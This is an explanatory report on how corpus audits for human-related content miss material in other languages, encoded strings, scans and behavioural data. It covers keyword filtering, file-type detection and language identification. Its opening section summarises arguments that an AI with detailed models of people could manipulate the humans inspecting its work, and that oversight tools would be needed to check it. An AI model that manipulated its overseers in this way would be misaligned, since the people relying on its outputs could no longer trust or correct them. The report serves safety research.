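# What corpus audits miss in non-English, encoded and non-prose data

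## How a corpus audit works and where it fails to look

A training corpus is the text and other data from which an AI model learns, and a corpus audit is a systematic check of what the corpus contains. Audits have many purposes, such as finding private data or instructions for weapons. This report covers a rarer kind, for researchers who want a domain-restricted model. They train the model only on chosen subjects, such as mathematics or physics, so that it learns little about people or about itself. The auditor looks for human-related content, meaning text that describes people, data that identifies them, or records of their choices.

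Most audits search with lists of English words and classifiers trained on English text. But a science corpus also contains foreign-language papers, scanned journals, instrument logs, strings in odd encodings and perhaps a few million recorded games. English tools can skip all of these without raising an error.

### Why anyone wants a corpus without people in it

Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case in a 2019 essay, *Thoughts on Human Models*. Their main example is an AI system that designs a city's transit network, which people then inspect. If the system has a detailed model of what people approve of, it can produce a design that looks good but isn't, and the inspectors are badly placed to notice because the system has modelled their judgement. If it has modelled only transit, their approval is better evidence that the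 design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs, because a faulty system mostly lacks the means to manipulate people unless it has a detailed model of human psychology. They mention training data only in passing, saying that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world seems much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a training plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract science, engineering and mathematics problems, and would use transparency tools (methods for inspecting a model's internal workings) to check that it never reasons about anything outside that sandbox. The plan therefore relies on these checks as well as on clean data. Hubinger acknowledges that a model confined to the sandbox could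 still build other models that reason about things outside it. He also acknowledges that STEM AI cannot help align later AI systems with human wishes, since its safety depends on the model not reasoning about humans at all. A LawZero team led by Yoshua Bengio argues that models which learn by imitating human-written text may pick up human drives. They propose building a predictor without goals of its own, rather than removing people from the corpus.

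Rohin Shah of DeepMind raised the main objection to avoiding human models in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, a conversation Bensinger published in 2021. When humans oversee how a system thinks, the system will probably learn about them in order to satisfy them, so a ban on human models also rules out this kind of oversight, which might have made the system a lot safer. Shah doubts that any plausible route to safe AI involves very little human modelling. Garrabrant replies mostly that both risks are real but far fewer people work on avoiding human models. The disagreement is unresolved, but it affects how strict an audit should be. Kumar and Garrabrant hold that if human modelling is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all. Removing most of the information about people from a corpus may then be a poor compromise, because the model loses much of what oversight would need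 and still learns something about its overseers.

### The standard audit, and one real filter

A standard audit starts with text extraction, in which software strips the markup from web pages, pulls the words out of PDF files and saves the result as plain text. The auditor then searches every document for a list of keywords and counts the matches, which takes very little compute compared with running a model. Documents with enough matches go on to a topic classifier, a trained model that scores a text for whether it concerns the unwanted subject. Finally, the auditor sets a cut-off and deletes every document that scores above it.

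Auditors run the steps in that order because of cost, and each step processes only what the previous one passed on. A document that yields no text, or text without any listed words, never reaches the classifier, so a better classifier would not catch it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe a filter of this type in detail in *Deep Ignorance*. They targeted biology rather than people, and wanted language models that lack "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning harmless facts that stand in for what a maker of biological weapons would need. To test the filter, they trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

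Their keyword list came from 15,231 scientific papers that experts had labelled as containing such knowledge. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from each paper and then checked that each term indicated biological risk on its own. The team kept the 6,178 terms that were concentrated enough in the labelled papers. A random sample in the paper includes "phlebovirus" and "aedes albopictus" (a mosquito), but also "bioinformatics", which has little connection to weapons.

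In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a document goes to a classifier only if it contains two or more listed terms. The threshold is "more than two" in one sentence of the paper, but "two or more" elsewhere in the paper and in the plain-language post about the work. Of the 409,935,485 pretraining documents, 91.58 per cent fell below the threshold, so about 375 million went into training after only a string search, without a classifier scoring them.

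The classifier was ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. It splits long documents into chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above the cut-off. The team set the cut-off low, at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, because they preferred to delete too much rather than too little. At that setting, the filter removed 4.96 per cent of the documents in the annealing mix, a final 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data (a token is a word or piece of a word). At a cut-off of 0.5, it removed 2.02 per cent.

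For the two main filtered models, the team used only the keyword list to filter the pretraining data, which was most of the training data. They deleted every document that met the keyword threshold, about 34.5 million or 8.42 per cent of pretraining documents. The classifier ran on the annealing mix of one of the two models, and on pretraining data only in variants described in an appendix. Using it more widely would not have caught anything the keyword list missed, because it checks only the documents the list has flagged and can only save them from deletion.

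#### How much did it miss?

An audit is usually measured by its recall, the share of the unwanted content in a corpus that it flags. If a corpus holds 1,000 documents with human-related content and the audit flags 900 of them, recall is 90 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are unwanted. An auditor can easily estimate precision by reading a sample of the flagged documents, but recall is much harder to estimate because its denominator includes the unwanted documents the audit missed.

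O'Brien and colleagues report a recall of about 98 per cent for their keyword list. Most of the unwanted texts in their test were expert-labelled papers from the same collection that supplied the list, along with rewrites of those papers as lectures, articles and exams. Recall on these texts was 98.02 per cent. When the team added 1,027 ordinary web documents that Llama had labelled as unwanted, recall rose to 98.21 per cent, which is exactly the rise that would result if the list matched all of them. The list was bound to match them because the team had drawn them from documents the list had already escalated, so the test excluded any web page that the list had missed.

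The 98 per cent figure measures how well the list finds biology papers of the kind it came from, and is weak evidence of how well it works on the open web. The team say they did not measure their filters on the actual training data because labelling so much of it was too hard. Instead, they infer from test results that the filter must have caught enough. A model trained on data filtered by keywords alone scored 24.44 per cent on a biology test where guessing gives 25 per cent, while the unfiltered model scored 36.34 per cent. This seems a fair inference for a narrow technical subject, though the same filtered model still scored 35.37 per cent on a multiple-choice version, well above chance.

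The inference applies poorly to knowledge about people. O'Brien and colleagues themselves suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small subset of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as toxicity. Knowledge about people is probably more like the general tendencies. Some of it is precise, such as a name and an address, but much of it, such as what people want and what they find convincing, is scattered through text on every subject.

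#### Languages and code

The pretraining data contained little foreign-language text because it came from DCLM, an English-language web corpus. The annealing mix contained more, including many translation exercises. The filter removed some of this text, including a set of English sentences with French translations, one of them about drought monitoring. The team note that their classifier was trained only on English text and suggest this may have caused false alarms. They did not measure how much unwanted French text the filter let through.

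Their account of the pipeline has no separate step for code. Posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, went through the same filter as everything else, and most of the posts it removed were probably removed by mistake. One was a question about how to protect compiled .NET software from reverse engineering.

Finding text about people with a word list would be harder than finding text about viruses. Some biological terms happen to work across languages, as *Aedes albopictus* does in Finnish and English papers, but "mother" does not. Words for people are also common in text that isn't about people. Programmers write about parent and child nodes, and chemists about reducing agents. Raising the threshold to reduce these false positives will also exclude some real matches. EleutherAI, the research group that led the training, came to think that filtering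 too little is a more common problem than filtering too much, since deleting about a tenth of the data did little harm on most benchmarks. That may well be true for a corpus of physics and games too, but it would need to be tested separately.

### Four ways to miss something

Take the sentence "My mother is a nurse". Any English keyword list for people ought to match it. An audit can still miss it, or miss something equally informative, in four ways:

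- The software never reads the material. The sentence stands in a scanned letter, and the extraction step skips image files.
- The software reads the material but does not decode it. A configuration file contains `TXkgbW90aGVyIGlzIGEgbnVyc2U=`, which is the same sentence in base64, a common way of storing data as plain characters.
- The software has readable text but does not recognise the subject. "Äitini on sairaanhoitaja" is the sentence in Finnish, and it matches nothing on an English list.
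- The software correctly finds that the material describes nobody, yet the material records what people did. A file of chess games has no sentence about anyone in it, only the moves that two players chose.

The distinction matters because each failure needs a different repair. A scanned letter needs optical character recognition (OCR), software that extracts text from images. A base64 string needs a decoder, and Finnish text needs a classifier that works in Finnish. People who find that an audit has missed something tend to look for a better classifier, which helps only with the Finnish text. Some documents also need more than one repair. If the scanned letter is in Finnish, the audit needs both OCR and the Finnish classifier.

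Chess games are difficult to audit because a classifier that checks whether text concerns people correctly labels them as not about people. The auditor has to ask instead what a model could infer about the players from their moves. There may be no clear point at which to stop asking this. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them, and by that standard every problem set in a mathematics corpus contains a little information about the choices people made in writing it. An auditor can try to reduce such traces but probably can't remove them all.

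### Audit what the model will receive

A workable rule is to audit data in the form in which the model will receive it, so that auditors don't spend months on material no model will see. Text inside an image matters only if developers train the model on the image or on its OCR output. If they train on OCR output, the auditor should check that output, because a keyword list will miss "mother" misread as "rnother", while a model may still be able to use it. If they train on the images themselves, the auditor should check the images too, because a family photograph can show people without containing any text.

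The audit that counts is the one run on the final version of the corpus, because the data can change after filtering. O'Brien and colleagues deleted documents from one annealing mix and replaced them with others that the keyword list had escalated and the classifier had cleared. The substitution was careful, but it still changed the corpus after filtering. Translation and automatic rewriting do the same on a larger scale.

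A corpus audit doesn't cover what a model reads in its prompt. When EleutherAI put the abstract of a biology paper into the prompt, the models trained on filtered data answered questions about it almost as well as the model trained on unfiltered data. Likewise, a model that learned nothing about people in training can still read about them in what its users type.

### An invented corpus

Suppose a developer wants to train a domain-restricted model on science and games, and has gathered 100 billion tokens, counting each image as the tokens the model would receive for it.

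| Part of the invented corpus | Billions of tokens | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| English prose | 80 | Papers, textbooks, rule books |
| Prose in other languages | 4 | Papers and textbooks |
| Encoded text | 1 | Base64 strings, Unicode escapes |
| Scans and images | 5 | Old journals, diagrams, photographs |
| Tables and logs | 8 | Measurements, server records |
| Behavioural data | 2 | Game moves, clicks |

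Each row is a stratum, a part of the corpus that the auditor examines separately because its contents share a format, script or language. Sorting files into strata takes work, including language identification, the automatic labelling of a text's language. It is useful because a single recall figure for the whole corpus can hide a complete failure in one part. An audit that flagged nearly all the human-related content in English prose and none in other languages would still have fairly high overall recall if most of that content were in English.

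An English-only audit has no suitable tools for 20 billion of these tokens, a fifth of the total, but the size of the problem also depends on what the tokens contain. Most of the 80 billion tokens of English prose might be about proteins and prime numbers, while the 2 billion tokens of behavioural data could consist almost entirely of people's choices.

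## Listing the corpus by file type, script and language

In the table of the invented corpus, we already know which tokens are English prose and which are server records. With a real corpus, nobody knows this at the start, so the auditor first has to assign every byte to a stratum.

The auditor sorts the corpus into strata by first detecting the content type of each file, then counting the characters in its text by script (the writing system, such as Latin or Cyrillic), and finally identifying the language of each line. Anything that fits no category goes into a separate stratum. The sizes of the strata should add up to the size of the corpus. This simple check can reveal a folder that the software skipped without reporting an error.

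### File types

Sorting files by extension is unreliable because people rename files and extensions get lost when data moves between systems. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) note in *Magika* that a significant portion of the files on VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, end in .file or .virus, which don't identify the format.

Detectors therefore look at the bytes. Older ones, such as the Unix command `file`, rely on hand-written signatures. These work well for binary formats, many of which always begin with the same few bytes, but much less well for text. Fratantonio and colleagues show a short piece of JavaScript that `file` labels as plain text unless someone deletes the spaces around an equals sign.

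Google built Magika, a small neural network, to identify file types more accurately than older tools. It takes 512 bytes each from the start, middle and end of a file and outputs a probability for every content type it supports. The team trained the first version on 24 million files of 113 types from VirusTotal and the code-hosting site GitHub, then tested it on 1.2 million others. Its average F1 was 99 per cent. The best older tool reached 88 per cent on the types it supported.

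F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a corpus holds 100 CSV files (plain-text tables with comma-separated columns). A detector labels 80 files as CSV, and 60 of those labels are correct. Its precision is 75 per cent, its recall 60 per cent and its F1 about 67 per cent. A second detector with 60 per cent precision and 75 per cent recall would have the same F1, but an auditor worried about missing CSV files would much prefer the second one.

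Magika's 99 per cent score is an average over file types, and Google's test set held roughly equal numbers of each. Fratantonio and colleagues advise users to weight the per-type scores by their own mix of files. For web text this lowers the figure somewhat, since Magika scored 94 per cent on HTML and 92 per cent on Markdown. It scored 84 per cent on the generic type TXT, but the team describe those samples as random strings of characters, so this is weak evidence of how Magika handles ordinary prose.

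Version 1.0 of Google's Magika recognises more than 200 file types (*Announcing Magika 1.0*, 2025). Several of the new types are likely to turn up in a science corpus, including Jupyter notebooks (which mix code with prose), HDF5 and NumPy files for numerical data, and Parquet files for large tables. The announcement gives no accuracy figure. On the project's GitHub page, Google claims about 99 per cent average precision and recall on its own test set.

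In an outside test, Nandan, Brautbar and Raff (2026) measured a lower average F1 of 90.6 per cent for Magika 1.0.1 on text files from open-source projects (*Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification*). Magika scored 85 per cent on TeX, the format in which many mathematicians and physicists write their papers, 84 on CSV, 63 on HTML and only 31 on .txt files. The comparison probably favours the rival tool they were proposing, because they had trained it on files from the same source as the test. They also work for CrowdStrike, a security company. The .txt score is partly an artefact of labelling, since some .txt files on GitHub contain code or configuration settings. A detector that recognises the code presumably loses marks for it, although that answer would be useful to an auditor.

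Even so, the gap between 99 and 91 per cent is a good reason not to use the detected type to decide whether to read a file. Magika reads at most 1,536 bytes of each file. If somebody pasted a letter a third of the way into a two-megabyte server log, Magika would still classify the file as a log. Auditors can use the type to choose a tool for opening the file, but any text inside still has to go through the later steps. For archives such as ZIP files, they have to extract the contents first and then run the detector again on the extracted files.

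Magika has a separate confidence threshold for each file type, set to achieve 99 per cent precision. If no type clears its threshold, the tool labels the file TXT or UNKNOWN. Files labelled TXT can go on to the script count. Files labelled UNKNOWN are unassigned for now, as are archives that won't open.

### Scripts

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, also lists each character's script. Counting characters by script therefore takes only a lookup table, and the counts are exact if the software decoded the bytes correctly. They can show, for example, that 3 per cent of the letters in a file are Cyrillic even when a language classifier labels the whole file as English.

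Unicode lists digits, spaces and most punctuation marks as "Common" because they don't belong to any one script. It makes sense to leave them out of the script percentages and count them separately, because a page made up almost entirely of Common characters is more likely to be a table than prose.

Script counts can't separate languages that share an alphabet. The Finnish sentence "Äitini on sairaanhoitaja" and its English translation, "My mother is a nurse", are both in Latin script, and Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian all use Cyrillic. Scientific text also produces false alarms for Greek, since a few Greek letters in a physics paper are usually variables. It helps to look for long runs, because forty Greek letters interrupted only by spaces are probably a sentence.

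Text from old files can be counted under the wrong script. Before Unicode, Russian computers often stored text in an encoding called Windows-1251. If the extraction software assumes a Western European encoding instead, "Мама" (Russian for "Mum") comes out as "Ìàìà", which counts as Latin script and isn't a word in any language the auditor has tools for. A line made up mostly of accented letters is therefore worth checking.

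### What a language score means

Auditors use language identification to separate languages that share a script. Most identifiers work on n-grams, which are short runs of characters. The three-character n-grams in "mother" are "mot", "oth", "the" and "her". The frequency of each n-gram varies greatly between languages. For example, "the" is very common in English, while "äit" appears in Finnish and almost never in English.

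The identifier fastText, which many corpus builders use, learns a list of numbers for each n-gram during training. Given a text, it averages these lists over all the n-grams present and calculates a score for each language from the average. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If s(English) is the score for English, then

p(English) = e^s(English) / (e^s(English) + e^s(Finnish) + …)

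with one term below the line for every language the identifier covers. The most probable language becomes the label, and a corpus builder who wants only English keeps the texts where p(English) is above some threshold.

This probability is the classifier's confidence that English is the right single label for the text, not the share of the text that is in English. Suppose a classifier knows only English and Finnish, and English scores 8 points higher than Finnish on pure English text and 8 points lower on pure Finnish text. The classifier averages over n-grams, so if a share q of a document's n-grams are English, English leads by 8q − 8(1 − q), or 16q − 8. The probability of English is then 1/(1 + e^−(16q − 8)).

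| Share of the document in English | Lead for English | p(English) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −1.6 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 54% | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| 70% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 0.99 |

The 8 points are made up, and real language identifiers often choose among a hundred or more languages. But any averaging classifier that assigns very high confidence to pure text will show the same steep climb around an even split.

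*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a fastText filter that keeps a document if its English score reaches 0.65. The filter removed 2.5 per cent of the pool. According to the report, it identifies documents "as containing English text", which is about as much as such a score can support. With the invented classifier, a document that was 54 per cent English and 46 per cent Finnish would pass this threshold, and all of the Finnish would enter the training data. This does little harm in a general-purpose model, but an auditor who assumed the filter's output was English prose would search it with an English keyword list, which would find nothing in the Finnish half.

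Other teams have chosen different thresholds. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier open corpus, gives 0.5. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that C4, a web corpus from 2019, kept only documents with an English probability of at least 0.99. However, C4's builders used a different identifier, and the thresholds of two identifiers aren't directly comparable. A stricter threshold helps but doesn't guarantee pure English, since the invented classifier passes a document that is one-fifth Finnish even at 0.99. A stricter threshold will also exclude more real English that looks odd, such as dialect or very short notes.

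### Whole documents or single lines

All these filters label a document as a whole. *Automatic Language Identification in Texts* (2018), a survey of the field, found that most methods assume a document is in one language, though a few estimate how much of it is in each language.

Assuming that each document has only one language works poorly for this kind of audit. A physicist might write a paper in English but thank her mother in Finnish in the acknowledgements. The thanks may be the paper's only human-related content, yet make up perhaps 1 per cent of its text. Every document-level threshold will classify the paper as English. If the auditor labels each line separately, the acknowledgements go into the Finnish stratum, where somebody might read them.

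Labelling the language of single lines is less reliable than labelling whole documents, because a short line contains few n-grams. *mOSCAR* (2024), a multilingual corpus of web text and images, addresses this by labelling each piece of text on a page and summing the probabilities for each language, weighted by the number of characters in the piece. Without the weighting, a French page with many buttons marked "Subscribe" and "Cookies" could be labelled English. *mOSCAR* uses the sums only to choose one language for the page. An auditor could keep the sums for every language and divide them by the length of the page to estimate roughly how much of it is in each language, which a document-level score does not show.

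*Multilingual Open Text Release 1* (2022), which describes a corpus of news in 44 languages, also reports that CLD3, one of Google's language identifiers, tends to label web addresses as English. The corpus builders filtered by paragraph to remove English paragraphs from articles in other languages, and by document to drop articles that were mostly in the wrong language.

Sorting a corpus by language can also break documents apart. Early versions of OSCAR, a large multilingual web corpus, grouped neighbouring lines in the same language and treated each group as a document. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) reports that this left single-language pages more or less whole but completely destroyed multilingual ones. An auditor can avoid this problem by storing a document number and a line number with every label. The auditor can then use the labels to sort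 the text into strata for reading, and keep each document whole when deciding whether to remove it.

### How often identifiers are wrong

Published accuracy figures for language identification are often above 90 per cent, but many of them come from clean text. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested how well these figures hold for web pages. More than eighty volunteers, mostly from the language-technology community, marked up pages in languages they knew, producing a set of 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties. Most of the pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The team ran eight identifiers on this set and on older test sets such as FLORES+, which consists of professional translations.

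| Identifier | F1 on FLORES+, languages covered | F1 on CommonLID, languages covered | CommonLID languages covered | F1 on CommonLID, all 109 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 | 68 | 49.5 |
| fastText | 92.2 | 72.6 | 74 | 49.3 |
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 | 96 | 60.4 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 76 | 47.4 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 55 | 34.3 |
| pyFranc | 80.4 | 61.3 | 70 | 39.3 |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 | 57.8 | 86 | 46.4 |
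| AfroLID | 67.9 | 43.5 | 23 | 9.2 |

GlotLID, the best of the eight identifiers on FLORES+, falls from 96.5 per cent there to 68.6 per cent on CommonLID's web text, counting only the languages it covers. CLD2, an older and much faster identifier, has the highest CommonLID score on the same measure, at 79.3 per cent. Some of GlotLID's fall may come from the choice of languages, because its FLORES+ average includes 204 languages and its CommonLID average includes 96. The choice of languages may also explain some of CLD2's lead, because it covers only 68 of the CommonLID languages, probably the easier ones. When Ortiz Suarez and colleagues pooled all their test sets and kept the 76 languages that seven of the identifiers share, GlotLID scored 91.6 per cent and CLD2 84.7.

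Large language models didn't beat GlotLID either. On a smaller sample from the same 76 languages, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.8 per cent and GlotLID 93.5. On a set of 1,351 languages, GPT-5 scored 70.3 per cent and GlotLID 90.0. Newer models may well do better, but running one over billions of lines would be expensive.

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing language identifiers to pick pages for speakers of small languages, who could have searched random web pages for years without finding their own language. They acknowledge this as a key limitation, since text that no identifier recognises was unlikely to get into the test. Three of those identifiers, fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID, are also among the eight systems tested, which may have skewed the results. The recall test by O'Brien and colleagues has a similar problem, because its web documents had all matched the keyword list already.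 Recall on the open web may well be worse than on CommonLID.

The F1 averages in the table count every misidentification as an error, but some matter more to an auditor than others. If an identifier labels Slovak as Czech, the text still goes to someone who reads a closely related language, whereas if it labels Slovak as English, the text goes to tools that can't process it. CommonLID may slightly understate the second kind of error, because its team removed stray English by deleting most lines in other languages that a simple identifier labelled as English, and this probably removed some difficult foreign lines too. An auditor who wants to know how often foreign text passes as English will have to measure it on lines from the corpus being audited.

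### Foreign text in English corpora

In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) measured how much non-English text supposedly English corpora contain. They ran fastText on every line of five corpora and of the first 50 million documents of C4, and counted a line as non-English if another language scored above 0.6. They estimated that each corpus contained between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens. The training data for RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, was 0.78 per cent non-English. For T5, a model trained on C4, the share was 0.22 per cent, even though C4's builders had used the 0.99 threshold.

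Even small percentages can represent many tokens in a large corpus. If 0.78 per cent of the 80 billion tokens of English prose in the invented corpus were in other languages, that would be 624 million tokens, on top of the 4 billion already in the stratum for other languages.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer also found that models did better in languages that were more common in their training data. They measured how accurately each model labelled words as nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in about fifty languages, and compared this with the amount of training text in each language. For the larger version of RoBERTa, the rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. It was about 0.3 for BERT, an earlier model, and 0.13 for T5, possibly because T5 has no tokens for many characters outside the Latin alphabet. These are only correlations, and the decisive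 experiment, retraining the models on text verified to be English, had not been done. Accuracy at labelling parts of speech also doesn't show that a model has learned anything about people. Still, the results suggest that models can learn from non-English text even when it makes up less than 1 per cent of their training data.

The counts are unreliable, as Blevins and Zettlemoyer found when they checked 200 "non-English" lines from each corpus by hand. The Stories corpus had the most errors, with 55 lines in plain English, many of them snatches of dialogue, and another 22 containing no natural language. In C4, only 4 of the 200 lines were errors of either kind, but 22 mixed English with another language, which line-level labels can't separate. The check measures only precision. Nobody read a sample of the lines that fastText had labelled English, so the amount of non-English text it missed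 is unknown.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer concluded that removing all the foreign text from a large web corpus is probably impossible. A recent audit suggests that it is at least possible to get the share very low and to check it. For *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (August 2026), Zhou, Salhan and colleagues needed models that had each learned only one language. They used Goldfish, a family of small language models with a separate model for each of 350 languages. Before relying on the models, they took 5,000 lines from each of the training corpora they used and identified the language of each line with GlotLID.

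Their main analysis covers nine languages, including English. In each of the other eight corpora, at most 0.1 per cent of the lines were classified as English: 5 of the 5,000 lines in Hindi, 4 in French, and 1 or none in each of the rest. In the English corpus, GlotLID assigned no line to another language with a confidence of 0.9 or more. Outside the main analysis, the corpora for smaller languages contained more English, with 1.54 per cent in Swahili and 0.76 per cent in Tagalog.

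The Goldfish corpora are far smaller than a modern training set, at about 1,000 megabytes per language for the largest models, compared with 305 gigabytes for C4. A sample of 5,000 lines also can't measure very small shares precisely. Five hits is 0.1 per cent of the sample, but that count would not be surprising if the true figure were 0.2 per cent. Still, the method takes little work, and an auditor could repeat it on every stratum that is supposed to be in one language.

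### What is left over

GlotLID labelled 97.4 per cent of the lines in the German Goldfish corpus as German and confidently assigned 0.1 per cent to other languages, which leaves about 2.5 per cent with an uncertain label. These uncertain lines hardly matter to Zhou and colleagues, who were worried about English, but they could matter a good deal to someone looking for human-related content, because nobody knows what they contain.

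Corpus builders often discard text they can't label confidently. The pipeline in *CCNet* (2019) discards any web page whose most probable language scores below 0.5. An auditor has to count such text when it is in the corpus, because the model will learn from it. The unassigned stratum therefore holds everything that earlier steps failed to place: files of unknown type, archives that won't open, lines too short to label (Ortiz Suarez and colleagues dropped lines under 10 characters), lines on which two identifiers disagree, and strings that look encoded. Recording why each item is there helps the auditor resolve it, because a locked archive needs a password and a short line may only need the context of neighbouring lines. Reading a random sample by hand before doing anything else is also useful, since strange material tends to collect here.

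A stratum's label can also be wrong. *Language ID in the Wild* (2020) found that the share of OSCAR text in the right language ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the language. Some of the corpora contained only noise that the identifier had misclassified based on its n-grams. If an identifier labels 40 megabytes of a physics paper collection as a rare language, the auditor should read a few dozen lines before hiring a translator.

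## Recognising human-related content in other languages

After sorting the text, the auditor may have a stratum of Finnish but not know which lines concern people. There are four ways to find out: translate the text and run an English classifier on the translation, use one classifier that works in many languages, write a keyword list for each language, or ask a large language model to read the text. The methods differ a lot in cost, and even more in which languages they work for.

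### Translating first

Translation lets an auditor reuse tools built for English, and lets people who can't read the original language check the results. But it is slower than classification, because a translation model also has to generate about as many tokens as it reads, one at a time.

Machine translation also works best for languages that already have good tools. *mSTEB* (Beyene, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tested large language models on several tasks in more than 200 languages. It scored translations with ChrF++, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 66 when translating into English from western, northern and southern European languages, but only 46 from African languages.

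Translation errors are easy to overlook because the output is usually fluent English. In Turkish, "Deniz" is both a first name and the word for "sea", so "Deniz uyuyor" ("Deniz is asleep") can be translated as "The sea is asleep", and the English classifier then detects no person. Translating everything makes sense for a small stratum in languages that machine translation handles well. In larger strata, translation is more useful for letting the auditor read only what another method has flagged.

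### One classifier for many languages

A multilingual encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers in any language it was trained on. An auditor can train a classifier on the embeddings of English examples and then run it on Finnish text. XLM-R, an encoder trained on 100 languages, has 550 million parameters, which is small enough to run on a whole stratum.

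Adelani, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIB-200*, measured how well this works. They labelled 1,004 English sentences with one of seven topics, such as health, sports or politics, and applied the labels to professional translations of the same sentences, covering 205 languages and dialects in all. They then compared four kinds of classifier:

- a simple n-gram classifier trained on about 700 labelled sentences in the language being tested
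- XLM-R trained on the same sentences
- XLM-R trained only on the English sentences
- GPT-4, an OpenAI model, with a question in English and no training examples

| Language or family | N-grams, same language | XLM-R, same language | XLM-R, English only | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59.9 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 76.6 |
| Uralic (3 languages, including Finnish) | 62.1 | 89.6 | 89.1 | 74.8 |
| Indo-European (79) | 62.3 | 86.2 | 82.4 | 66.6 |
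| Turkic (11) | 64.8 | 85.1 | 80.2 | 59.2 |
| Sino-Tibetan (9) | 68.8 | 65.4 | 57.9 | 40.6 |
| Atlantic-Congo (34) | 61.3 | 57.9 | 41.4 | 29.2 |
| Nilotic (5) | 58.6 | 53.7 | 34.8 | 10.1 |

Training on English alone, rather than on the language itself, lowered the share of sentences labelled correctly by half a percentage point for the Uralic languages and by 19 points for the Nilotic languages of East Africa. For the Nilotic languages, the simple n-gram classifier also beat XLM-R however the team trained it.

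Most of this gap depends on whether the encoder's training data included the language. Adelani and colleagues found that XLM-R scored around 90 per cent on languages with a moderate or large amount of text on the web. It scored above 80 per cent on almost every language with at least a tenth of a gigabyte of text in its training data.

Encoders do worse on scripts they did not see in pretraining. On Santali, an Indian language with its own alphabet, XLM-R scored 24.6 per cent even after training on Santali sentences, slightly below the 25 per cent it would have scored by answering "science/technology" every time. IndicBERTv2, an encoder built for Indian languages, scored 65.5 per cent. Extra training on African languages helped XLM-R with many of them but not with N'Ko or Tamazight, because it has no tokens for their scripts. An auditor with a stratum in such a script should look for a regional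 encoder or train an n-gram classifier. The classifier needs about 700 labelled sentences. The *SIB-200* annotators took up to a minute over each sentence, so one person could label enough in about twelve hours.

The scores need some caution because the test sentences are translations, cleaner than real web text, and the four annotators agreed only moderately, even in English. "People" is not one of the seven topics, so the scores measure how well a classifier works in a language and are little guide to how much human-related content it would find.

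#### What carries over from one language to another

In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) studied transfer between languages in a related task, selecting high-quality web pages. They trained small classifiers on embeddings from a version of XLM-R, each on a different group of languages, and used them to score French pages. They compared each classifier's ranking of the pages with that of a classifier trained on French. The rank correlation was 0.89 for a classifier trained on Romance languages including French, and 0.88 for one trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic.

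For Romance languages without French, the correlation was only 0.71. Turki and colleagues suggest that the classifier had learned patterns of Spanish and Italian grammar that don't quite fit French. But this classifier was also trained on different examples, so the drop may have nothing to do with grammar.

The team also trained billion-parameter language models on the French pages that each classifier picked. The model trained on the Nordic classifier's choices averaged 41.5 per cent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 40.9 for the French classifier's choices and 39.5 without filtering. The Nordic classifier's lead over the French one is too small to mean much, since a different random seed could shift French results by 0.8 points.

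Turki and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers may partly have learned to recognise Wikipedia formatting and question-and-answer templates, which look alike in every language. Similarly, if a classifier for human-related content were trained mostly on English letters and biographies, it might learn to recognise those formats and miss a mention of someone's mother in the acknowledgements of a Finnish physics paper.

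Cut-offs carry over to other languages less well than rankings. The Nordic classifier ranked French pages sensibly but gave them low scores, with nine in ten below 0.027. An auditor who chose a cut-off on English text and applied it to every language could therefore flag far too little in some of them. It is safer to read a sample in each language and set the cut-off from that.

The team also tried training on near misses. When they replaced the random web pages in their negative examples with fluent pages of little value, the French benchmark average rose from 40.9 to 41.7 per cent. That gain is again about the size of the random variation, though Spanish also improved slightly. For human-related content, the near misses would be sentences about parent nodes and reducing agents, in as many languages as possible.

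### Asking a large language model

A large language model needs no training examples, can follow a definition of human-related content written in plain English, and can explain its answers. Its main drawback is the computation it requires. Reading a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a model with 27 billion parameters needs about fifty times as much computation as XLM-R for the same text.

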